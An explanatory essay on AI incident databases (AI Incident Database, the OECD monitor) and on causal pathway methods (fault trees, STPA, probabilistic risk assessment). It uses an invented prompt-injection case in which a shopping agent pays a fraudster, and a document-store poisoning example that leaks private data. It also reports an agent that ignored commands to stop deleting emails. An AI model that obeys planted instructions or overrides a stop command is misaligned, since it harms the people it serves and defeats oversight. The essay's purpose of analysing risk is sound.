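# Incident Databases and Causal Pathway Models as Ways of Understanding AI Harms

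## What incident records and causal models are

People who study how AI systems cause harm use two main methods. One is to collect reports of past harms. Several organisations keep an AI incident database, a public collection of records that editors or software compile, mostly from news reports. Each record describes an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or is alleged to have done so. The other method is to work out in advance how a harm could happen. An analyst starts from a property of an AI system, such as a tendency to follow any instruction it reads, and sets out the steps by which that property could lead to injury or loss. This sequence is a causal pathway, and each step in it, from a cause to its immediate effect, is a link. A pathway model explicitly describes one or more pathways, as a diagram or with probabilities.

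Hardly anyone argues for using only one of these methods. A database editor needs some idea of cause to decide whether an event belongs in the collection, and a modeller needs evidence to judge whether the steps in a model are realistic. People disagree about which method to rely on more for a given decision, since someone redesigning a product and someone drafting a regulation may need different things.

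### Origins in aviation and nuclear safety

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Washington Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. Investigators blamed a poor chart and confusion over air traffic terms. According to NASA, they also learned that a United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. That crew had misunderstood its clearance in the same way, according to *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016). The investigators recommended a system for reporting such events, and NASA opened one on 15 April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. In an early report on the system, NASA counted 130 alert bulletins, of which 108 had received replies and 70 had action under way. By the time of *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the number of reports had grown from about 3,000 a year to 32,000.

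Nuclear engineers had the opposite problem of too few accidents to learn from. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States and none had released much radioactivity, so the risks in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had to be "estimated, rather than measured". The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how Norman Rasmussen, the engineer in charge, proposed to calculate probabilities for chains of component failures and combine them. His team drew event trees, which start from a first failure and branch forward as each safety system works or fails, and fault trees, which start from a failed system and trace back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could explain it. The team had data on pumps and valves, though not on meltdowns, and estimated about one chance in 20,000 of a core melt per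 reactor per year. Critics attacked the figures, and the commission disowned the executive summary. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island suffered a small loss of coolant, made worse by operator error. The NRC historian's later account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that the 1975 study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

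The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions for governments to share. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses, which are events that almost caused harm, as hazards.

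The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be "alleged", a lawsuit qualifies before any court has ruled on it. The editors record what public sources claim without trying to settle every claim. The definition's "near harm" category includes events that the OECD would file as hazards, but only if something independent of the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power is therefore a case of near harm, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually is not, because its safeguard worked as intended. If a paper only shows that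 a model is open to attack, the editors file it as an "issue".

The two treat allegations more similarly in practice than on paper. The OECD's own monitor uses language models to label news events as incidents, hazards or neither. The software then labels each article about an event, and the event takes the majority label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so its monitor can also count a reported harm as an actual one.

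The field disagrees about whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that most policy definitions are based on harm that has occurred, while other definitions also include harm that could have occurred. Laws add narrower terms, such as "serious incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Anyone comparing totals from two collections should first check whether each one counts near misses, since one total may include events that harmed nobody.

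### One event in two forms

In an invented case, a customer asks a shopping agent, an AI program that browses and buys on a person's behalf, to order a laptop. A fraudster has hidden an instruction for AI agents in one of the web pages the agent reads. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction and prepares a payment to the fraudster. A filter that screens outgoing payments lets it through, the customer taps "approve", and the fraudster receives the money.

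A database editor turns this into a record with a cautious title, such as "Shopping Agent Reportedly Sent Customer's Payment to Fraudster", and a date, such as 3 March 2026. The editor names the company that built the agent, the company that offered it to the public, the customer who lost the money and the system involved. The editor then describes what happened in about 500 characters and lists the sources below, starting with a newspaper article and perhaps later adding a court filing. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the editor adds the filing to the existing record because a new document about the same event is not a new incident.

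A pathway modeller writes down something else:

planted text → agent obeys → filter misses it → customer approves → money lost

The chain has no date and no victim. It describes a way money could be lost, and the modeller could have drawn it before anyone had lost any. It also includes the filter and the approval screen, which a journalist might never have heard of. But it gives no evidence that events have ever happened this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modelling as mapping pathways from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe they are. The paper takes inspiration from the reactor study but warns that the study's method assumes engineers can identify in advance the ways a system fails. That assumption is a poor fit for AI systems that handle open-ended tasks.

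Small changes to the story move it from one category to another:

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The customer loses the money | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| The agent's own filter blocks the payment | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A researcher shows in a test that the attack works | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

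The pathway is nearly the same in all four rows, but the rows differ in where it is interrupted or in whether anyone's money was at stake.

### Particular and general causal claims

A particular causal claim is about what caused one event, such as "The planted text caused this customer's loss." A general causal claim is that one kind of thing tends to cause another, such as "Planted text causes agents to lose people's money." Philosophers call this the distinction between token and type causation. An incident record can support a particular claim, whereas the links in a pathway model are general claims.

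A particular causal claim does not imply a general one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of someone who reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. Reaching for the cigarette caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not cause stains in general. The laptop payment could be a similar fluke. Perhaps the customer approved it by accident, with an unlocked phone in a pocket. The planted text would still be a cause of the loss, but a designer would learn very little from the case about how such payments usually get past customers.

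A general causal claim also doesn't establish what caused a particular loss. Even if planted text causes losses in general, and this customer's agent read a page that contained some, the money may have gone because a thief had the customer's password. A general claim can even be true without a single case behind it. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one, and the philosopher Ellery Eells used this example to argue that general claims cannot just be generalisations about particular ones. Other philosophers disagree, and some, in the tradition of Hume and Mill, explain particular causes by general regularities. The plutonium claim is still worth acting on, and a pathway modeller who warns of a harm that has not yet occurred wants people to act on the warning in the same way. But that warning is harder to assess, because we know less about AI agents than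 about plutonium.

A general claim can also be true without specifying how often something happens. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true even though most mosquitoes do not carry it. Similarly, "planted text causes losses" could be true whether one attempt in ten succeeds or one in ten million.

### Counterfactuals

Claims of both kinds are commonly explained through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the filter had blocked the payment, the customer would still have the money." In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of particular causation on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that a cause, on this view, is "something that makes a difference" to what happens afterwards. Database editors use a rough version of the idea.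 Atherton and McGregor have them ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system, and exclude the event if so.

A well-known weakness of the simple test is that it fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The first assassin killed the dictator, but the dictator would have died even without that shot. Lewis dealt with this by tracing the chain of dependence from cause to effect. The death depends on the bullet in mid-air, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's aim, but no such chain runs from the second assassin. The words "in substantially the same way" serve a similar purpose in the database. If the fraudster had a telephone scam ready in case the planted text failed, the customer would have lost the money anyway, but by another route, so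 the agent still counts as implicated.

Chance also complicates the condition that the effect would not have happened without the cause. For example, a bomb might be wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely it is to explode. If someone turns the dial up and the bomb goes off, turning the dial was a cause. But the bomb might have gone off at the lower setting, so we can't say that it would not have exploded otherwise. Lewis therefore loosened the condition to require only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. We need the looser version for AI agents because the same agent may obey a planted instruction on one visit and ignore it on the next.

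### Taxonomies and causal models

A taxonomy sorts events into categories. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29-field reporting form, which includes a field on how the AI system relates to the incident. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Submitters may choose several. For the laptop payment, they could reasonably choose "contributing factor" for the agent, "failure to act" for the filter, "intentional misuse" for the fraudster and "human error" for the customer. These labels help researchers find and count similar cases, but they do not show whether a better filter would have prevented the loss.

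Even the "causal taxonomy" in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, is a way of sorting risks by entity, intentionality and timing. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a repository can usefully run several taxonomies at once because they help answer different questions, and the AI Incident Database does so.

A causal model says what would change if someone altered a step. In its simplest form it is a set of equations, one for each effect. Let T, O, M, A and L stand for the five events in the payment chain (text planted, agent obeys, filter misses, customer approves, money lost), each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The model is then:

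O := T, M := O, A := M, L := A

The sign ":=" means that the left side takes its value from the right side, not the reverse. To find out what a better filter would do, the modeller deletes the equation for M, sets M to 0 and leaves the rest alone. Philosophers and statisticians call this an intervention. A and L become 0 and the customer keeps the money, while T and O stay at 1, meaning the text is still on the page and the agent still obeys it. Real links are less reliable than these equations, so a modeller can replace each equation with a probability.

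All of this assumes that a designer can change one link without disturbing the others, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls modularity. Some philosophers doubt that it holds in general, and it could fail in the payment case if customers who learn that the filter is good stop reading the approval screen. The better filter would then protect them along one path and expose them along another. Similarly, a contraceptive pill can promote blood clots directly but also lower the risk of them by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. In principle the two effects can cancel out. A modeller who draws only the first path will overestimate how much the new filter protects customers.

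## The case for collecting reported incidents

Part of the argument for incident databases is that modellers can use records of what has already gone wrong to find pathways they left out of a diagram without noticing. To judge this argument, we need to know how those records are made, because journalists, submitters and editors all shape the material before any analyst counts it.

### From a news story to a record

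On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. The filing is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database, and Atherton and McGregor use it as an example several times in their guide for editors.

Anyone can submit a source. For this case, a submitter would enter the address, title, author, publication date and full text of an article about the motion. An editor files the article as a "report", the database's term for a source document rather than the event itself. The editor then searches for an existing record of the event, using the names of the firm and the case and distinctive phrases from the article. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it. If not, the editor decides whether the event qualifies. A false citation in a court filing does, because the court and the other parties have to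 deal with it, but one in a private draft normally would not, because nobody relied on it.

Next, the editor writes the record, called an incident ID. The editor dates it to the day of the harmful event if a source establishes that day, and uses the article's publication date only as a last resort. The editor names Sullivan & Cromwell as the deployer, the organisation that used the system, and adds the general tag "law firms" so that researchers can find similar cases. The harmed parties are the participants in the bankruptcy case. If the firm has not disclosed which AI tool it used, the editor must not guess who built it, for instance from the firm's list of clients.

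The guide limits how strongly a title may state a claim. Editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a lawsuit is pending. When a company admits an event, they can state it outright but stay cautious about disputed causes. After a settlement without an admission, the wrongdoing remains "alleged", but editors can report a regulator's or court's formal finding directly. The title of Incident 1558 still contained "reportedly" in August 2026, and the October guide offers a version without the word as a model. These limits follow from the rule that editors do not adjudicate, and the guide describes a title as "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation".

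A faulty filing by another firm usually gets its own record. If new reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, editors revise the record and may remove it from the collection.

Some events are hard to divide into separate incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one record for the whole scandal but could as reasonably have one for each family, so the number of records depends partly on editorial choices.

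### Other collections

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of an editor in this role. The software draws on a commercial news feed and writes a short explanation of each label it assigns. One entry concerns a claim that an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had replaced most of a company's software developers. In its explanation, the software describes the information as "unverified and anonymous" but still classes the event as an incident because the description links the system to job losses. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have looked for a better source and put "allegedly" in the title.

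The monitor also includes a wider range of events. It lists a leak of more than nine million facial images from an AI-powered search service that had left a database unsecured. Atherton and McGregor would probably leave that out, since they exclude data leaks not caused by an AI component.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), relies on human review. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". As its name suggests, it also covers controversies.

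The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, after adding 148 records in three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). A later entry, about the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, is number 1783 on the database's *Chatbot developers* page. Incident numbers slightly overstate the total because editors retire duplicates. In mid-September 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many. Most of that gap could come from the monitor's broader definition and automatic collection.

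### Sorting the records

Researchers cannot do much with 1,700 short summaries until they are classified. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a framework for classifying them in 2023. Its annotators ask whether a harm was tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage, or intangible, such as a violation of someone's rights. They also ask whether the harm happened, nearly happened or might happen later. An event counts as AI harm only if a "chain of harm" directly connects the system's behaviour to the outcome. By 2024, annotators had applied the framework to 214 incidents. They still sometimes disagreed, even after repeated work on the definitions and examples.

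CSET's scheme concentrates on harm. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, wanted to get at technical causes, which news reports rarely give. Their scheme has three parts: the system's goal, the methods its builders used and the failures that led to harm. For a mistranslation, the annotator works as follows:

1. Read the goal, "translation", off the news report.
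2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods annotators assigned to them.
3. Combine these with expert knowledge to infer the likely method, such as a transformer neural network.
4. Search again for incidents that share both goal and method, and infer the likely failure, such as biased training data.

The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only more likely than not, and attaches the passage that supports it. In a pilot on 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". The share is higher for methods and failure causes alone, because the 51% also covers goals, which are nearly always known. Each incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. If annotators knew every goal, about 61% of the labels for methods and failure causes were "potential".

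The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents because people cannot keep up with the volume. The model reads the raw reports in the AI Incident Database and classifies each incident under several schemes, including the severity of the harm and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, then agreed on a label for each rating. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those labels.

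The two human reviewers did not agree very well with each other. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected from chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Several models did at least as well on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The team then used Claude Opus 4.6 to find unclear points in the instructions and propose clarifications. With the revised instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five schemes.

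This is encouraging but weak evidence. The team revised the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test, and on some of the schemes, changing a single label moves the score by ten percentage points. The team plans to hold back separate incidents for a later check. The baseline of 0.31 is also low, so a model can match it and still be a poor guide to how serious an event was.

### Six mechanisms of harm

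CSET's annotators noticed that similar sequences recurred in the chains of harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) grouped these sequences into six mechanisms, then checked the grouping against a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
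| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harm | Forum users made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices |
| Attack on the system | An attacker exploits a weakness in it | Users tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or shows bias | Software in Arkansas miscalculated care hours for over 19% of people in a disability programme |
| Failure of human oversight | People fail to catch the system's mistakes | Voice software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still invalidated more than half of them |
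| Integration harm | A working system disrupts its surroundings | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours |

AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the harm came from design or misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model an app uses. The list is useful to anyone who thinks AI harm comes only from faulty models, because it includes the Starbucks case, where the software did what its designers wanted and a test of its accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

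Hoffmann also concluded that harm had so far correlated only weakly with capability, and that regulators should not use computing power as a stand-in for danger. The evidence is a collection of examples in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious harm. These examples show that a system need not be advanced to be dangerous, but Hoffmann did not score the systems' capabilities and compare the scores with outcomes, so they don't show how harm varies with capability. Fake sexual images support Hoffmann's view. Image generators had existed since about 2017, but incidents surged when easy-to-use apps became widely available.

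Events in 2026 only partly support the conclusion. Atherton grouped the 148 records added between May and July by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 records, and political influence, with 25. A scammer doesn't need one of the most capable models to clone a voice. But 11 records concern AI agents and cybersecurity, and some of those events would have been hard to cause with weaker systems. In one, a language model reportedly drove a ransomware attack on a company's database. In another, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite commands to stop. Permissions can matter as much as capability. Meta's support chatbot reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts, and even a modest chatbot could do that if its operator let it change account details.

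The companies' own records contain far more such events. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, which roughly means AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Ten days later, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Hoffmann's conclusion therefore still describes most of the harm in the public record, but I would not extend it to the next few years, because the newest kind of event depends more on what the systems can do.

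### Who gets hurt by generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied only systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it collects incidents automatically and uses a broad definition. Two researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people affected and every contributing failure.

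In 301 of the 499 incidents, at least one failure was in how someone used the system. Malicious use accounted for 198 of these, many of them involving deepfakes. Another 80 involved use that was undisclosed or unwelcome, such as AI-generated art where people expected a human artist. Failures in development and testing appeared in 118 incidents, including 56 in which a system presented false information as fact. Design problems, mainly in how developers gathered training data, appeared in 112, and problems with a system's release in only 9. The categories overlap because an incident can involve more than one failure, as when a lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented and both the chatbot's error and the lawyer's contribute to the harm.

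Most incidents hurt people who had not used the system. The largest category, harms to autonomy, had 178 cases, mostly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. The victim was someone other than the user in all but one of these cases. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens an ordinary form of accountability, in which the people who enjoy a technology's benefits also bear its risks.

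Two coding rules call for some caution in reading the result. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake. When an incident had more than two harms, they kept the most severe, judging severity partly by how large a group was affected. This second rule favours harms to communities and society over harms to a single user, but it applies only to some incidents and is unlikely to explain the whole result.

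In an earlier study, by contrast, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, and found that most harmed the person using the system and were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. The two teams also classified incidents differently, which could explain some of the difference.

The MIT AI Risk Repository tracker, which covers all kinds of AI, classifies about half of incidents as intentional and only 2% as arising before a system's release. Malicious actors are its largest category. In earlier figures from the repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, they accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Their higher share in 2025 helps explain why the studies' findings differ. Hoffmann sampled the whole database, where older failures of prediction and recognition software make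 up a large share, while Li and colleagues looked at the newer systems that fraudsters favour. Priorities based on the full collection would therefore differ from those based on its latest year.

### What the databases' supporters argue

Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, began work on it in 2018. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) starts its argument from aviation, which became safe because the industry studied its failures. AI companies had no collective memory of their own failures and kept repeating them. Without a shared record, McGregor writes, "every product team starts from zero".

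Supporters also point out that these harms have already happened, so people can act on them without first defending a forecast. Hoffmann argues that preventing harm requires knowing how it arises in practice as well as in theory, and offers the six mechanisms as a starting point for companies that must model risks under the EU's code of practice. On this view, modellers take pathways from incident records and work them out in detail.

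Incident records contain harms that theorists had missed. While coding their incidents, Li and colleagues found that AI-generated material was overburdening places meant for human work, a harm that appeared in none of the earlier literature they had reviewed. They counted 26 such incidents. Machine-written submissions, for example, had overwhelmed magazine editors and led several magazines to close their submission pages. Atherton's list includes scammers who used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to get the dogs' owners to pay fake vet bills, and an apparently AI-generated image that misled South Korean authorities searching for an escaped wolf. An analyst could have thought of these cases in advance, but a list of pathways drawn up without incident reports would probably not have included them.

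Anyone can download the database and check an analyst's work, which they can't do with a company's internal logs. Editors also record who was harmed, usually as a group such as "elderly scam victims", and name private individuals only when there is good reason to. This can draw attention to neglected victims. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through local coverage and added at least 15 incidents that had received little attention abroad. The cluster is a result of that search, so it can't be used to judge whether Kosovo has more AI harm than its neighbours.

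Companies and governments were meant to contribute their own incident records, but McGregor acknowledges that after eight years few do. Companies know the most about their failures, but a candid written account of a harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and that governments start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal.

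### The missing technical detail

The main objection is that, without company records, incident collections depend on news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail to prevent a repeat. Turri and Dzombak discuss the state of incident documentation in *Why We Need to Know More* (2023). Li and colleagues cite that paper for the point that most classifications of AI harm do not address how the harm comes about.

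Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that reports of car accidents often give no technical details that would distinguish one fault from another. One Tesla braked suddenly in a tunnel, allegedly while driving itself, and another mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. These faults may need different repairs. Li and colleagues could not examine the components of any system in their study and describe their results as "strictly correlative". They can report that malicious use often accompanies impersonation, but they cannot tell which safeguard would have stopped it.

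Paeth and colleagues reply that some uncertainty is unavoidable and should not deter anyone from reporting. Even a developer may not know what happened, because a customer has modified the system or the logs are incomplete. Mandatory reporting would not recover lost logs. Aviation and cybersecurity investigators face similar gaps and still collect incidents. The editors address the uncertainty by recording it openly, as Pittaras and McGregor do with their "known" and "potential" labels, so that others can correct a label when better evidence arrives.

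This is a good reason to keep records, but it does not fully answer the objection. An engineer cannot safely redesign a product around a cause that is only "potential". Early labelling mistakes may also be repeated, because annotators consult earlier labels when they judge a new case. If they wrongly blame biased training data for the first few mistranslations, they are more likely to blame it for the next. The comparison with aviation also overstates the evidence available, because a crash investigator can examine the wreckage and question the crew, while a database editor often has only a newspaper article.

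Lawsuits sometimes reveal the details later. When software in Arkansas cut disabled people's hours of home care, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error, despite repeated complaints. According to Hoffmann, it emerged only when a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, which had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy.

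## The case for mapping causal pathways in advance

The Arkansas error was found only after people had lost hours of care. A pathway modeller tries to find such an error before the software is built, by asking how someone could end up without care and what would have to go wrong first. Safety engineers have developed several methods for this, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

### Fault trees and event trees

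The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's guide, describes how to build a fault tree. The analyst chooses one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and writes down its immediate causes. The analyst then does the same for each of those causes, working downwards until the remaining causes are failures of basic parts. Going one step at a time makes it harder to jump to a favourite root cause and miss the causes in between.

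Logic gates connect the levels. With an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the example of a plant that loses all its on-site DC power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. With an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test, and each of these cases is a more specific version of "the valve is closed".

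For the invented laptop payment, part of the tree could read:

money lost = agent obeys AND filter misses AND customer approves

filter misses = filter is off OR payment looks ordinary

The analyst can then list the smallest combinations of events that produce the loss, known as minimal cut sets. This diagram has two, each with three events. Suppose the analyst remembers that a thief with the customer's password could pay straight from the account. That adds a cut set with only one event, and no safeguard in the diagram would stop the thief. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend using cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify and fix first.

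An event tree for the same case would run forward from the moment the agent reads a page with planted text. The first branch is whether the agent obeys the text. If it does, the next is whether the filter stops the payment, and if the filter doesn't, the last is whether the customer refuses it. The tree has four endings, and the customer loses money in only one of them. Analysts often use the two trees together, with an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for the ways each safeguard in it could fail.

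### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both kinds of tree direct attention to the wrong things. Her *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) argues that models built on failures and straight chains of causes represent software errors and complex human decisions poorly. They also miss how an organisation can drift into danger through many small decisions, none of which was a decision to take more risk.

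*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear the decks. The device had worked as its designers intended, and nothing was wrong with the ferries.

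Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
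4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to them, such as missing or misleading feedback.

For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types of unsafe control action. Each has a counterpart in the invented payment:

| Type of unsafe control action | Laptop payment |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The filter does not block the payment |
| Someone or something gives an unsafe command | The customer approves a payment to the fraudster |
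| A command comes too early or too late | The bank freezes the account after the money has left |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent's permission to pay outlasts the laptop order |

Perhaps the customer's approval screen displays whatever recipient name the agent supplies, and the agent copied "Laptop Store" from the planted text. The customer approved what the screen showed. An analyst looking for a broken part could easily miss the problem, because the screen worked as its designers intended. An analyst who asks what feedback the customer had would find it, and might have the screen take the name from the bank instead.

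Thomas's later *STPA Introduction* (2024) analyses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in the same way. The unsafe control action was a command that shut down the thrusters while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. The computer issued it because the landing legs had vibrated as they unfolded, causing their sensors to signal a touchdown. Leveson and Thomas say this false signal was expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it.

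Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method themselves, and they give no figures, referring readers instead to presentations at STPA workshops. Fault trees are also less limited than the criticism suggests. The *Fault Tree Handbook* distinguishes a failure from a fault, which can occur when every part works. Its example is a general in the American Civil War who sent three successive orders by three messengers, all of whom arrived, but in the wrong order. An analyst who thought of the ferry problem could put it in a fault tree too. STPA's main advantage may be that its questions make analysts more likely to think of such problems. It produces a list of safety requirements but no estimate of how often the harm will happen.

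### From what a system can do to what it could harm

Unlike a reactor, a general-purpose AI system has no fixed list of uses, so Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start with the system's properties. They sort these into capabilities, such as planning, domain knowledge, such as biochemistry, and affordances, such as internet access. Affordances are the inputs and surroundings that let the system act. A fourth category covers what could be harmed, from a person's privacy to an ecosystem.

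An assessor goes through the categories one item at a time:

1. Imagine the item at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harms become possible.
2. Consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, as well as harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful.
3. Trace a pathway forward from the item to a harm, and trace others backward from known or imagined harms to what they would require.
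4. Estimate how severe the outcome would be and how likely each step is, given the steps before it.
5. Write down the evidence and assumptions, then read the overall risk level off a standard table.

Their worked example resembles the laptop payment. A system answers questions using a store of documents and can add new ones to it. An attacker gets the system to store a document containing hidden instructions. When the system later retrieves that document while handling a routine query, it follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. An assessor can work forward from the system's ability to take in outside documents, or backward from the leaked data by asking what could have released it. Working backward might also bring up other causes, such as an employee's stolen login.

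Some pathways continue well beyond the system, where a diagram of its components would not show them. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a bias in diagnostic software that slightly harms many patients. The bias spreads as other healthcare providers adopt similar models, and becomes established as medical practice adapts to the software.

In simplified form, the likelihood calculation for misuse is:

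P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors choose from nine broad bands of likelihood and six levels of severity. The lowest likelihood band covers chances below one in a trillion. Assessors can use test results as evidence for individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would consider how closely the test matched real conditions before relying on that figure.

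The method favours caution. When one part of the system produces several scenarios, the report card shows the highest risk level among them, and when a team still disagrees after discussion, it keeps the highest estimate. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious warning. But a team that thinks of more scenarios will tend to report a higher risk, so scores for two systems are comparable only if the assessors were equally thorough. The workbook was still in its first user tests when the paper appeared, and Wisakanto and colleagues left it to later studies to find out how consistent different assessors are.

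### Seven dimensions and a flowchart

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes a broader view and starts from six kinds of catastrophe that people already discuss. They range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to environmental damage and war. Chin describes each one on seven dimensions, shown here for two of them:

| Dimension | Question | Cyberattack | Gradual loss of control |
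|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to do harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed or fail at its task? | Succeeds | Varies |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause it? | Varies | Varies |
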